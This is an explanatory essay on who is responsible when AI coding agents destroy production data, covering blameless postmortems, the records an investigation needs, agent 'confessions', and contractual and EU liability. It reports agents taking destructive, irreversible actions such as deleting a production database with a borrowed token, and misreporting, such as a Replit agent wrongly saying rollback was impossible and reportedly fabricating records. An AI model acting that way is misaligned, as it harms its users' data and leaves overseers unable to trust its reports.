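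She foresaw the harm better than anyone but could do little about it. Her manager also knew, because she had told him, and he could have had the role changed or stopped the upgrades. He is culpable, and so is the other team if it heard about the problem and ignored it. She could have refused to use the agent, but if she would have lost her job for refusing, we shouldn't blame her much for continuing. This excuse gets weaker as the stakes rise, so we would expect more resistance from an engineer at a hospital whose agent could delete patients' drug records.

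| Engineer | Control | Foreseeability | Culpable? | Who else to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted needless access | High | High | Yes | The vendor, if it promised a safeguard |
| Followed the rules and was misled | Some, but no reason to use it | Low for this claim | No | The author of the procedure |
| Had to use the tool | Low | High | Little or not at all | Her manager and the team that set the role |

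Real cases are rarely this clear. Amazon's target for weekly AI use put pressure on its developers, but it concerned coding tasks, and no report suggests that it required anyone to let an agent change production without a second approval. If an employer requires an engineer to use a tool but lets her decide how much access to give it, she is closer to the first engineer than to the third.

Managers face pressure as well. People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems* reports on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, 80% of whom were working under an AI mandate driven by their chief executive. If the third engineer's manager had passed on her warning and his superiors had ignored it, the blame would shift to them under the same test.

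### Is accountability without control fair?

The second and third engineers aren't culpable, but their companies will probably still ask them to explain what happened. Many people in technology are used to this. In the same survey, which IBM (2026) published in June, two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells products for governing AI, so it has an interest in the result. No executive fully controls the work of a thousand people, so "fully" is also a high standard.

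The usual argument is that accountability comes with a role and doesn't imply blame, so people can be accountable even for what they couldn't prevent, though this seems unfair. The team lead in the earlier example has to explain an outage that happened while she was on holiday because she accepted that duty with the job, and nobody thinks worse of her for the outage. Customers also need one person who has to give them an answer, because otherwise each team could send them to the next.

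The delegating engineer should do more than a bystander would. In an essay on moral luck, Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would comfort the driver and tell him he wasn't to blame, but we would find it odd if he felt no worse than someone watching from the pavement. Williams calls what the driver feels agent-regret. The second engineer did nothing wrong either, but her task ended in the loss, so it is reasonable for her to explain what she saw and help restore the records, even though a colleague at the next desk has no such duty.

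The reply holds only if the consequences for the engineer stay within the limits of accountability. An employer can fairly ask her to write an account of the outage, attend a review and help with the repair. If it also withholds her bonus or dismisses her, it is treating her as culpable and needs to show that she did something wrong.

The role also has to come with the means to fulfil it. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* argues that people who are accountable for AI need a lot of power and a funded mandate, and that the work can't be a side job. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, assigns accountability to human roles but warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, who are "formally responsible but practically powerless". For an operations engineer, those means include the authority to narrow the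 agent's access and to stop it.

The engineer also needs information. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that an organisation with a duty to explain an automated decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. An engineer can have the same problem if the vendor keeps the agent's logs or if the records don't show which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that no one can begin to assess whether a human was negligent before identifying the AI system that acted and connecting it to a person. Amazon's separate identities for agents provide that connection, so an investigator knows whom to ask first, but they don't show that this person was careless.

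Holding an engineer accountable for something she can't control may also achieve very little. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to compare making AI developers liable with making operators liable, and finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it induces operators to monitor the system. This is a theoretical result about legal liability, but the reasoning carries over to a workplace. An engineer who has to answer for the agent's access will check it if she can change it, but if she can't, she will mainly learn to put her objections in writing.

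This suggests a way to divide responsibility between Brandwine's deployer and IBM's executive. The engineer who delegated the task should answer for her own decisions, including the instruction she gave, the access she chose and her response to any warnings she saw. Whoever approved the agent for production should answer for the conditions she worked under, including the default permissions, the workload and the pressure to use the agent. That person must also answer if no one can explain why the agent had the right to delete a database.

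### Is an agent like a junior colleague?

Engineers often compare an agent to a capable new colleague, and some companies manage agents that way. SiliconANGLE's *From performance reviews to pink slips* (2026) describes IBM's plan for a "digital worker lifecycle", in which a company hires agents, gives them credentials, puts them to work and eventually retires them.

An engineer who delegates a task to an agent can be judged much as if she had delegated it to a person. A senior engineer might give a new graduate the production password and tell him to "clean up the old databases". If he deleted the wrong one, most engineers would blame her more than him, because she chose someone who didn't know the system, gave him a vague instruction and more access than he needed, and didn't check his work. She wouldn't be excused because he typed the command, or because an agent did.

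The legal scholar Noam Kolt develops the comparison in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), using the economic theory of principals and agents. A principal is anyone who has another party act for them, such as a client who hires a lawyer. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has to use discretion because no instruction covers everything, and may not be loyal to the principal. The same is true of an engineer's AI agent. It has read log files she hasn't, it fills the gaps in her instruction, and it may pursue the task at the expense of something she cares about more.

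People deal with these problems in human agents by giving them incentives, monitoring their work and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods may not be effective for AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Brandwine makes a similar point about incentives, noting that AI agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their job or going to jail.

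Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A senior engineer might supervise three juniors and talk to each of them every day. If she runs eight agents and each makes one change a minute, she has 480 changes an hour to follow, or 7.5 seconds for each. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an agent may create other agents or pass part of its task to existing ones. The person who is liable afterwards can't supervise each act, and she is also responsible for agents she may not know exist.

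An agent also lacks some protections that a junior colleague provides. A nervous graduate will probably ask before deleting a production database, while the agents that Ji and colleagues tested mostly guessed. The graduate is unlikely to repeat a bad mistake, but an agent may repeat it the next day unless someone changes its instructions or its access. The graduate's first six months are a fair guide to the seventh, but an agent's record is less reliable because the vendor can replace the underlying model overnight.

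The comparison between an AI agent and a graduate fails most seriously when we assign blame. If the graduate ignores a clear warning, he is partly to blame for the loss, and the senior engineer is responsible only for how she delegated. An agent can't take any of the blame. The American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) asks what good it would do to blame a computer. Satisfice, a software testing consultancy, notes that the law can make employers liable for their human agents, but that a machine has no standing in society and can't be liable for its own actions.

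The engineer does not automatically take on the blame that would have gone to the graduate, because she was no more careless in delegating to an agent than she would have been in delegating to him under the same conditions. Some of that blame may belong to the vendor, which has no real equivalent in the human case because it trained the agent and supplied copies with identical weaknesses to thousands of employers. If the vendor also took reasonable care, some of the blame that a person would have deserved belongs to no one.

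## How should an organisation investigate a failure caused by an agent?

After a serious outage, operations teams write a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what they will change. Many teams keep blame out of it, even when somebody was careless, because they need the people involved to describe honestly what they did. They still need this when an agent ran the command that caused the outage. But investigators can't learn why the agent ran it just by asking the agent, so they depend much more on records.

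### The blameless postmortem

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, advises teams to decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem, such as those involving any loss of data. Teams writing a blameless postmortem assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. They then look for why that information was wrong or incomplete.

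*Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a 2012 essay that John Allspaw later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, explains how the online marketplace investigates failures. Engineers describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events, and Etsy promises not to punish them for what they describe. Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, argues that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers learn less about how people really work, and the same conditions cause another failure.

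An engineer might run an agent as administrator because a read-only role takes ten minutes to request. If she fears for her job, she may say she thought the task needed administrator rights. The company can fix the request form if she feels safe enough to say that her whole team skips it because it is slow.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* chapter in a companion workbook describes a failure of ordinary automation. A program that retires old machines stopped partway through a job, so engineers ran it again. By then its list of machines to erase was empty. Because of a bug, the program treated the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The chapter includes a deliberately bad postmortem that proposes to "make humans less error-prone". A better postmortem proposes, among other things, that no single operation may affect machines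 across certain boundaries. Google reports that the changes greatly reduced the damage from a similar incident three years later. This is one company's account of two incidents, and Google gives no figures for its broader claim that its postmortems lead to fewer outages.

### Does this let careless people off?

If a postmortem assumes that everyone acted properly, someone who did not can use it to avoid responsibility. Allspaw replies that whether this lets engineers "off the hook" depends on what the phrase means. Engineers at Etsy have to explain their mistakes to colleagues and help design the repairs, which holds them accountable without punishing them. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that some engineers emailed colleagues about their own mistakes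 so that others could avoid them. Google wants a named owner for every repair, because repairs without one are less likely to happen.

This reply works well for ordinary mistakes but less well for negligence. Allspaw argues that an action must have made sense to the person at the time, or they would not have taken it. That is true of almost anything people do on purpose, including driving home drunk. His argument is a reason to ask how the action made sense, but it doesn't show that the action was reasonable.

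A company needs a process separate from the postmortem for dealing with conduct such as an engineer repeatedly switching off a safety check after several warnings. That process should rely on logs and the earlier warnings. If it uses what the engineer volunteered in the postmortem, other engineers will stop volunteering information. Some careless people will avoid consequences when the logs are incomplete, and the company has to accept this if it wants honest accounts.

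### What changes when an agent took the action

Investigators can use logs to answer Allspaw's questions about what the agent did and what effects followed, but logs are much less help with what it expected or assumed. A promise of no punishment makes no difference to an agent, but it still matters to the engineer who wrote the instruction and to whoever set the permissions. Part of the explanation may lie with the vendor, whose staff don't attend the customer's postmortem and may have reasons not to share what they know.

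Ordinary monitoring provides only some of the information an investigator needs. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) gives the example of a request that fails because its address doesn't exist. A monitoring tool can report the failure but can't explain why the agent chose that address.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the software around it. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking or misreading a warning, and the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. The paper treats these errors as closest to the incident but as products of the other factors. A finding that the agent misunderstood the scope is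 therefore a starting point for further questions, as it would be if an engineer had made the mistake.

Investigators can run the same model on the same inputs in an isolated copy of the system as often as they like. They can't repeat an incident this way with a human engineer, who would remember what happened. If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs, but in none when the instruction names the environment, that is better evidence of a cause than any explanation the agent could give. The test requires the exact model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn, and it works poorly for rare failures. If the agent errs on average once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs will show no error about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

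### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list many kinds of record that developers and companies using agents should keep. For operations work, the list could look like this.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The instruction, earlier messages and standing rules | Whether anyone asked for the action, and whether a rule covered it |
| Everything the agent read, as it stood at the time | Whether wrong or planted information led to the action |
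| Each tool call, with its time and result | What changed, and in what order |
| The credential, and how the agent got it | Whether someone granted the access or the agent found it |
| Each approval, with the approver's name and the text on the screen | Whether that person could have seen the danger |
| The versions and settings of the model and harness | Whether investigators can rerun the task |
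| The state of the affected system before and after | What the company lost |

Investigators need the text of a document as it stood at the time of the incident, because documents change. Amazon attributed one of its retail incidents to advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If someone has since corrected such a page and the log holds only a link to it, the investigator will find correct advice and may wrongly conclude that the engineer ignored it.

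Approvals can mislead in the same way. In the online shop example, if the log entry is only "approved, 22:41" and the database is gone, the engineer appears to have agreed to the deletion. The text of the prompt would show that she saw only `terraform apply upgrade.tfplan`, which suggests the prompt was also at fault.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes this text as especially important because it often shows a model's intentions before the model acts on them. Ezell and colleagues add that the written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action, so investigators should keep it but check it against the tool calls.

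A company can't count on the vendor to keep these records. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. A team that discovers in June that an agent damaged an archive in March needs its own copy, stored where the agent cannot change it. The logs may contain customer data, so few people should be able to read them. Any credential in the logs should be identified without including the secret.

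### Why the log should name both the agent and the person

According to The Next Web, Amazon's logs record both the agent and the person it acted for. If an entry listed only the engineer, an investigator would ask her why she typed a command she may never have seen. The company also couldn't search for other changes by the same agent, or work out whether agents cause more outages per change than people do. If the entry listed only the agent, the investigator wouldn't know whom to ask about the agent's instructions and access.

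Separate identities help during the incident too, because the team can cut off the agent without locking out the engineer who has to repair the damage.

Many companies may lack such a link. Huang writes that only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but does not name the survey behind that figure. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that the company had created for another purpose, so Railway's log may well have identified the customer but not the agent. If so, an investigator would need Cursor's records to connect the two.

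### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Jer Crane questioned the agent that had deleted PocketOS's data, it generated its "confession" from the conversation so far. It had no stored record of what had made it choose the deletion. A question like Crane's makes an apology likely, and the agent could use the rules in the transcript to write one.

An investigator can check some of the agent's reply to Crane. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the agent as saying "you never asked me to delete anything", which the investigator can compare with the instruction. The agent also said it had not read Railway's documentation, and its tool calls would show whether it had. But the investigator cannot check its claim that it "guessed", because a guess and a confident mistake leave the same log.

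The agent may have confessed to breaking a rule that did not apply. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive git commands. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command. PocketOS may also have had broader rules, but an investigator who trusted the confession would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear prohibition and would miss the gap in this rule.

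Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he then rolled it back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. Huang, citing Fortune, writes that the agent invented 4,000 user records "to cover the damage". Timestamps could test part of that claim, since records created before the deletion can't have been meant to hide it. If the agent created them afterwards, a cover-up would be only one interpretation.

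When an agent is asked to explain a failure it caused, its reply draws on the transcript and can point an investigator to a file or command worth checking. But the reply may not give the real reason for the action. Even reasoning written before an action can misrepresent how the agent reached its decision, and an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the action at all.

### A short analysis of the PocketOS loss

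An investigator can list the conditions that contributed to the loss and who could have changed each one. The list here relies on Crane's account and on what Railway has confirmed about its interface.

| Contributing condition | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| A file the agent could read held a token that worked in production | PocketOS |
| A token created for managing domains allowed every operation, and Railway did not warn Crane | Railway |
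| The agent chose to delete a volume without asking or checking which environment used it | Anthropic, through the model's training; Cursor, through its harness |
| No guardrail stopped the agent from sending the request | Cursor; PocketOS, by restricting what the agent could run |
| The API deleted the volume at once and for good | Railway |
| The backups were in the same volume | Railway; PocketOS, by keeping copies elsewhere |
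| The newest separate copy was three months old | PocketOS |
| More than 30 hours later, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data | Railway |

If any one of the first four conditions had been absent, the deletion would probably not have happened. The others determined how much damage it did. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a late report does not explain the last condition. The analysis also reveals gaps in the public accounts, which do not include the full instruction or the tool calls, or explain how the token ended up in that file.

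"User error" fairly describes the stored token and the old backup. After that finding, PocketOS would remove the token and back up its data more often, but Railway's other customers would still have tokens with the same hidden permissions. "AI error" describes the agent's choice and suggests a different model or a stricter rule, which would leave the token in place for the next agent or a tired employee to misuse. Neither finding leads to the 48-hour delay that Railway added, which protects all its customers. A list of the conditions that contributed to the failure does, provided that a named person is responsible for each repair. For Railway's conditions, that could be someone at PocketOS who asks for a change and decides whether to move to another host if Railway refuses.

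Amazon's "user error" label for the Kiro outage is incomplete in the same way. The company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Investigators could test that claim by rerunning the task with Kiro and asking engineers how they would have handled it by hand. Amazon uses its own form of postmortem, called Correction of Error, even when customers notice nothing. Its internal analysis may be better than the public label suggests, since it changed the system after the outage by introducing peer review.

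### Did a usage target contribute?

Management decisions belong on the list if they made the failure more likely. Amazon's reported target for AI use is a candidate, but accounts of it differ. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* both give it as 80% of developers using AI at least once a week. Huang writes that engineers had to use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work, which would be far more demanding and is probably a misreading of the target.

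Under the weaker target, an engineer who had already used AI on Monday had no formal reason to use Kiro in production on Thursday. But Amazon's leaders tracked adoption closely, and a manager who wants good figures may push for more AI use than the target requires.

To find out whether the target contributed, an investigator would ask the engineers why they used Kiro for this task and what they thought would happen if they did it by hand. Messages from managers and performance reviews could confirm their answers. The company could also compare teams with and without a target. If teams with a target began to give agents more production work and skip the second approval more often after it took effect, while the other teams did neither, that would be strong evidence that the target contributed. If the engineers had chosen Kiro before there was a target, or if teams without one skipped approvals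 just as often, the target probably mattered little.

None of this evidence about the Kiro outage is public. Even inside a company it can be hard to get, because an engineer who blames a target is criticising her own managers. The lead investigator should therefore not report to whoever set the target. If the target contributed to the failure, the executive who set it should be responsible for the fix, which could be as simple as no longer counting work on production systems towards the target.

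## Who is legally liable for the loss?

Liability for a failure depends mostly on contracts that the companies involved accepted long before it happened. A postmortem can identify everyone who contributed to the failure without settling who pays for it. A hypothetical case shows how liability passes between the companies behind an agent.

A ten-person firm in California sells appointment software to 150 veterinary clinics. One of its engineers asks an AI agent to remove some unused test databases and, to save time, runs it under her own administrator role. The agent deletes the production database. The cloud platform deletes the automatic backups with it, as documented, and the firm's only separate copy is five days old. The agent comes from a small vendor, which advertises a guardrail against destructive commands in production and buys the underlying model from a larger developer. The clinics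 lose $90,000 from missed appointments, an average of $600 per clinic, and the firm spends $30,000 rebuilding the records.

### The clinics against the firm

Of the companies involved, only the firm has a contract with the clinics, so they will claim against it first. They must prove that it broke a promise in the contract and that this caused a loss they can put a figure on. If the firm promised daily backups, the breach is easy to show, and it makes no difference whether a person or an agent deleted the data. If it promised only reasonable care, the clinics must also show that it was careless. The administrator role and the old backup would help them show this.

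The firm's own contract usually blocks such a claim. Software companies commonly exclude liability for lost income and cap other damages at a few months' fees. Under those terms, a clinic might receive a small credit and nothing for its missed appointments.

A clinic could also sue for negligence, carelessness that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", except so far as the injured person brought the harm on themselves. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which American courts generally reject negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage, especially when a contract already covers the matter. Whether deleted data counts as property is disputed.

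### Can the firm blame the agent?

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bar applies to the firm, the vendor and the model developer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The law creates no new claim, so the clinics still have to prove a broken promise or carelessness. Defendants may also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm could argue, for example, that the vendor's guardrail should have stopped the command.

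Suppose the engineer had followed every rule and the agent had falsely reported that a backup had finished. The firm could argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the false report, and if the court agreed, a negligence claim would fail. The firm could not argue that "the agent did it". The two arguments are similar, and judges will have to distinguish them.

Agency law doesn't make an AI agent responsible for the loss, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A firm whose AI agent deletes a database is therefore in much the same position as if a faulty script had deleted it.

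Some scholars would change this. Anat Lior has proposed treating AI like an employee, and Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a similar model for companies' algorithms. Under such a rule, the clinics might recover damages even if every human at the firm had been careful. But courts would have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine, perhaps by comparing the agent with a competent engineer.

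In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected an argument much like the one that AB 316 bars. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

That case concerned wrong information, not an agent that destroyed data. The main accounts of the losses at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS, Replit and Amazon mention no court decision or settlement. Disputes like these could be resolved without a public record, because vendors' terms often require private arbitration.

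### The engineer and her employer

The clinics are unlikely to sue the engineer. She has no contract with them and probably couldn't pay $90,000, and her employer is normally liable for her mistakes. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, which American lawyers call *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it, and can insure against mistakes or pass their cost on through higher prices.

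A company is usually not vicariously liable for the mistakes of an independent contractor, such as a freelance engineer, though the firm would still have to keep its own promises to the clinics. An employer can also avoid liability if the employee was acting for her own purposes. If the engineer had been using the firm's servers at night for a side business, the firm could argue that her mistake had nothing to do with her job. Breaking a company rule is usually not enough to clear the employer, because an engineer who uses an AI agent the firm has forbidden to do her employer's work is probably still acting within her job.

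The firm could recover the money from the employee only if it proved that she was careless enough to owe it damages. California's Labor Code makes employees liable to their employer for culpable negligence, but it also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their job. German labour courts set the employee's share according to her degree of fault. She normally pays nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and most or all of it for gross negligence.

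An engineer who runs an agent with administrator access to save a few minutes might be grossly negligent, particularly if she had been warned. But she would reply that the firm gave her that access for everyday work and kept no recent backup. Suing her would also encourage her colleagues to hide their mistakes. Most employers can discipline or dismiss an engineer they think behaved badly, which costs less than a lawsuit.

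### The firm against the agent vendor

The firm has a contract with the vendor, so it would have to prove that the vendor broke a promise in that contract. Vendors promise very little in their standard terms. Suppose this vendor has copied the *Commercial Terms of Service* that govern business use of Anthropic's models and tools.

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account." The customer must also judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using them. This requirement seems written for text that someone reads before using it, but an agent's command may run before anyone has read it. Anthropic's consumer terms are more explicit and make the user responsible for "all Actions". However, the commercial terms define an output as a response to the customer's input, and an agent's command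 fits that definition, so their less explicit wording probably doesn't help the firm.

Anthropic supplies its services to businesses "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or free of errors. It promises to defend customers against lawsuits only when an outsider claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. If a customer seeks damages from Anthropic, the terms exclude indirect losses, "including lost profits, business, contracts, revenue, goodwill, production, anticipated savings, or data", and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even to negligence claims and foreseeable losses.

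If the firm has paid the vendor $6,000 over the past year, it can recover at most that amount, which is 5% of the $120,000. It might not get even that, because the terms list lost data among the excluded losses. The firm's lawyer could argue that the list only gives examples of indirect loss, and that the cost of rebuilding the database is a direct loss.

The firm's best argument against the limit concerns the guardrail the vendor advertised. In California, a contract can't excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and the state's courts generally don't let one excuse gross negligence. If the vendor knew that its guardrail often failed and kept advertising it, the firm could claim the whole loss. An honest mistake about how well the guardrail worked would probably not be enough. The evidence of what the vendor knew would be in its bug reports, which the firm doesn't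 have.

Disputes under terms like Anthropic's begin with 45 days of informal negotiation and then go to arbitration, in San Francisco for American customers and in Dublin for European ones. Both sides give up a jury trial and class actions. For a claim worth at most $6,000, a lawyer could cost more than the customer would win. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a ten-person firm usually has to accept the standard ones.

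Vendors have a reasonable argument for these limits. A company that charges a few hundred dollars a month can't insure every database its customers connect to its product, and the customer knows what the data is worth and can back it up. The argument is weaker for faults that only the vendor can find and repair. If a broken guardrail costs the vendor at most a year's fees per customer, the threat of a claim gives it little reason to test the guardrail properly.

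### The firm against the model developer

In the invented case, the vendor buys the model from the developer, with whom the firm has no contract. The limit on damages therefore doesn't normally bind the firm, but the firm also has no promise from the developer to enforce. It would have to show that the developer was careless in training or releasing the model and that this caused the deletion.

The economic loss rule is an obstacle to this claim too, as is American courts' disagreement about whether software is a product to which strict liability applies. The developer would also blame the vendor's software, the engineer's instruction and the administrator role. Research such as the tests by Ji and colleagues, in which agents often changed the wrong object, would help the firm prove that the developer could have foreseen the mistake, but it would also help the developer argue that the engineer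 could have foreseen it.

Anthropic supplies both the agent and the model in Claude Code, so an engineer who uses it has a contract with the model's developer. The same limit of 12 months' fees then applies to her employer's claim.

If the clinics sued the developer directly, the firm might have to pay part of the claim. Anthropic's commercial terms require its customers to defend it against outsiders' claims "related to" the inputs that they or their users provide, and the engineer's instruction is an input. The developer could therefore ask the vendor to pay, and the vendor could ask the firm to pay if their contract contained the same clause. The liability limit of 12 months' fees doesn't apply to this duty. The duty has exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breach of the agreement, but not for ordinary negligence. An arbitrator might well reject such a broad reading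 of "related to", but if not, the firm would have an uncapped duty to companies that owe it at most $6,000.

### The firm against the cloud platform

Cloud companies divide work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Amazon is responsible for "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", which includes deciding who has access, how to configure each service, and what to back up. The division depends on the service. On a rented virtual machine, the customer installs the operating system's security updates. Amazon installs them for a managed database, but the customer still controls who may delete the database.

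Under this division of responsibility, the firm bears the loss, because the platform carried out a valid request from an administrator. To recover the loss, the firm would have to prove that the platform broke a promise, such as one to keep deleted backups for a week. It can't make that claim here, because the documentation included a warning that the backups would disappear. Cloud contracts also limit the provider's liability. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, has long made customers responsible for backing up their content and limited most claims to 12 months' fees for the service concerned.

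A case like PocketOS's would be somewhat stronger because, by Jer Crane's account, Railway did not warn him how much access its token gave. A customer like him could argue that the platform had designed its interface carelessly, though the contract might still limit what he could recover.

SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), by the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case, argues that agents strain the shared responsibility model used in cloud computing. That model divides duties by layer, but an agent's authority is spread across AI models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. Vellante and Case want a new arrangement that settles what each party may do, who can halt an agent, who holds the evidence of its actions, and who bears the loss. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but standard contracts already place most of the loss on the customer.

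### How much stays with the firm?

The table shows who bears the $120,000 in different scenarios, assuming that the cloud platform pays nothing and that the firm recovers the full $6,000 from the vendor unless it proves fraud.

| Assumption | Clinics bear | Firm bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm promised backups and set no limit on claims | $0 | $114,000 | $6,000 |
| The firm's contract excludes the clinics' lost income | $90,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 |
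| The firm set no limit and proves fraud by the vendor | $0 | $0 | $120,000 |

The vendor pays the same amount in the first two rows, and the firm's contract with the clinics determines who bears the rest of the loss. A firm that makes generous promises to its customers but accepts a vendor's standard terms is insuring the vendor's product, usually without having priced that insurance.

Insurance may cover part of the loss, depending on the policy. Standard general liability policies in the United States cover injuries and damage to tangible property, but usually exclude lost electronic data. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts many of the industry's standard forms, has also offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. These would change little for the firm, because the older data exclusion already rules out its claim.

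Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' claims over faulty services, is a better fit. Some cyber policies pay only after a break-in, which excludes mistakes by an agent working under a valid administrator role, while others also cover accidental system failures. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a very broad AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, and a firm whose policy includes that wording would probably have to pay for the loss itself.

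### Would European product liability law help?

If the firm, its clinics and the vendor are all in the European Union, the contracts still matter most, but a new law removes some obstacles for certain victims. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

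The directive does not cover lost business data. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out the firm and any clinic that is a company. A vet who runs her clinic in her own name is a natural person, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, extend this exclusion to data used professionally "even if not exclusively so", and give the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason. Missed appointments are a purely financial loss, which does not by itself trigger liability under the directive.

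The directive could help a pet owner who kept private photographs in the clinics' app and lost them. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered a loss, and that the defect caused it. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Deleting the production database after a request to delete test databases might count as such a malfunction. The manufacturer can't use its contract to limit this liability. But if she can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, she may have no loss to claim.

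People whose personal data the firm lost may also have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and requires suitable security, including the ability to restore data after an incident. A claimant has to show that the firm violated the regulation and that the violation caused her damage, and damage may be hard to show for a missing vet appointment.

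### Does the AI Act require human oversight here?

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties on human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the provider's instructions, and to monitor how the system works. A company that gave one tired engineer hundreds of prompts a day would find it hard to show that it had met these requirements.

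Most agents that operate software probably fall outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the act but are not necessarily high-risk. In infrastructure, these duties apply to systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software for vet appointments isn't in any of these areas. A large cloud provider's data centre can be, but an agent there is covered only if it is intended as a safety component.

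The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, efficiency or performance do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts web servers in a data centre is therefore probably not high-risk. The European Commission gives a data centre's fire alarm control system as an example of a high-risk system.

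The European Commission interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Law firms emphasize different parts of the draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status, because a system must meet several conditions at once. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* stresses that systems that seem unrelated to safety can be high-risk because of what happens if they fail. Both readings can be right. An agent that updates an electricity company's billing pages would not be high-risk, while one that can change the software balancing the grid might be.

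A company that gives an ordinary coding agent such a job could take on the duties of a provider, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original vendor must normally cooperate and hand over technical documentation. Under the amended act, the vendor is exempt from this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors are likely to write that into their terms.

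The oversight duties for infrastructure also start later than planned, on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for a group of systems, and the National Law Review confirms that this group includes critical infrastructure.

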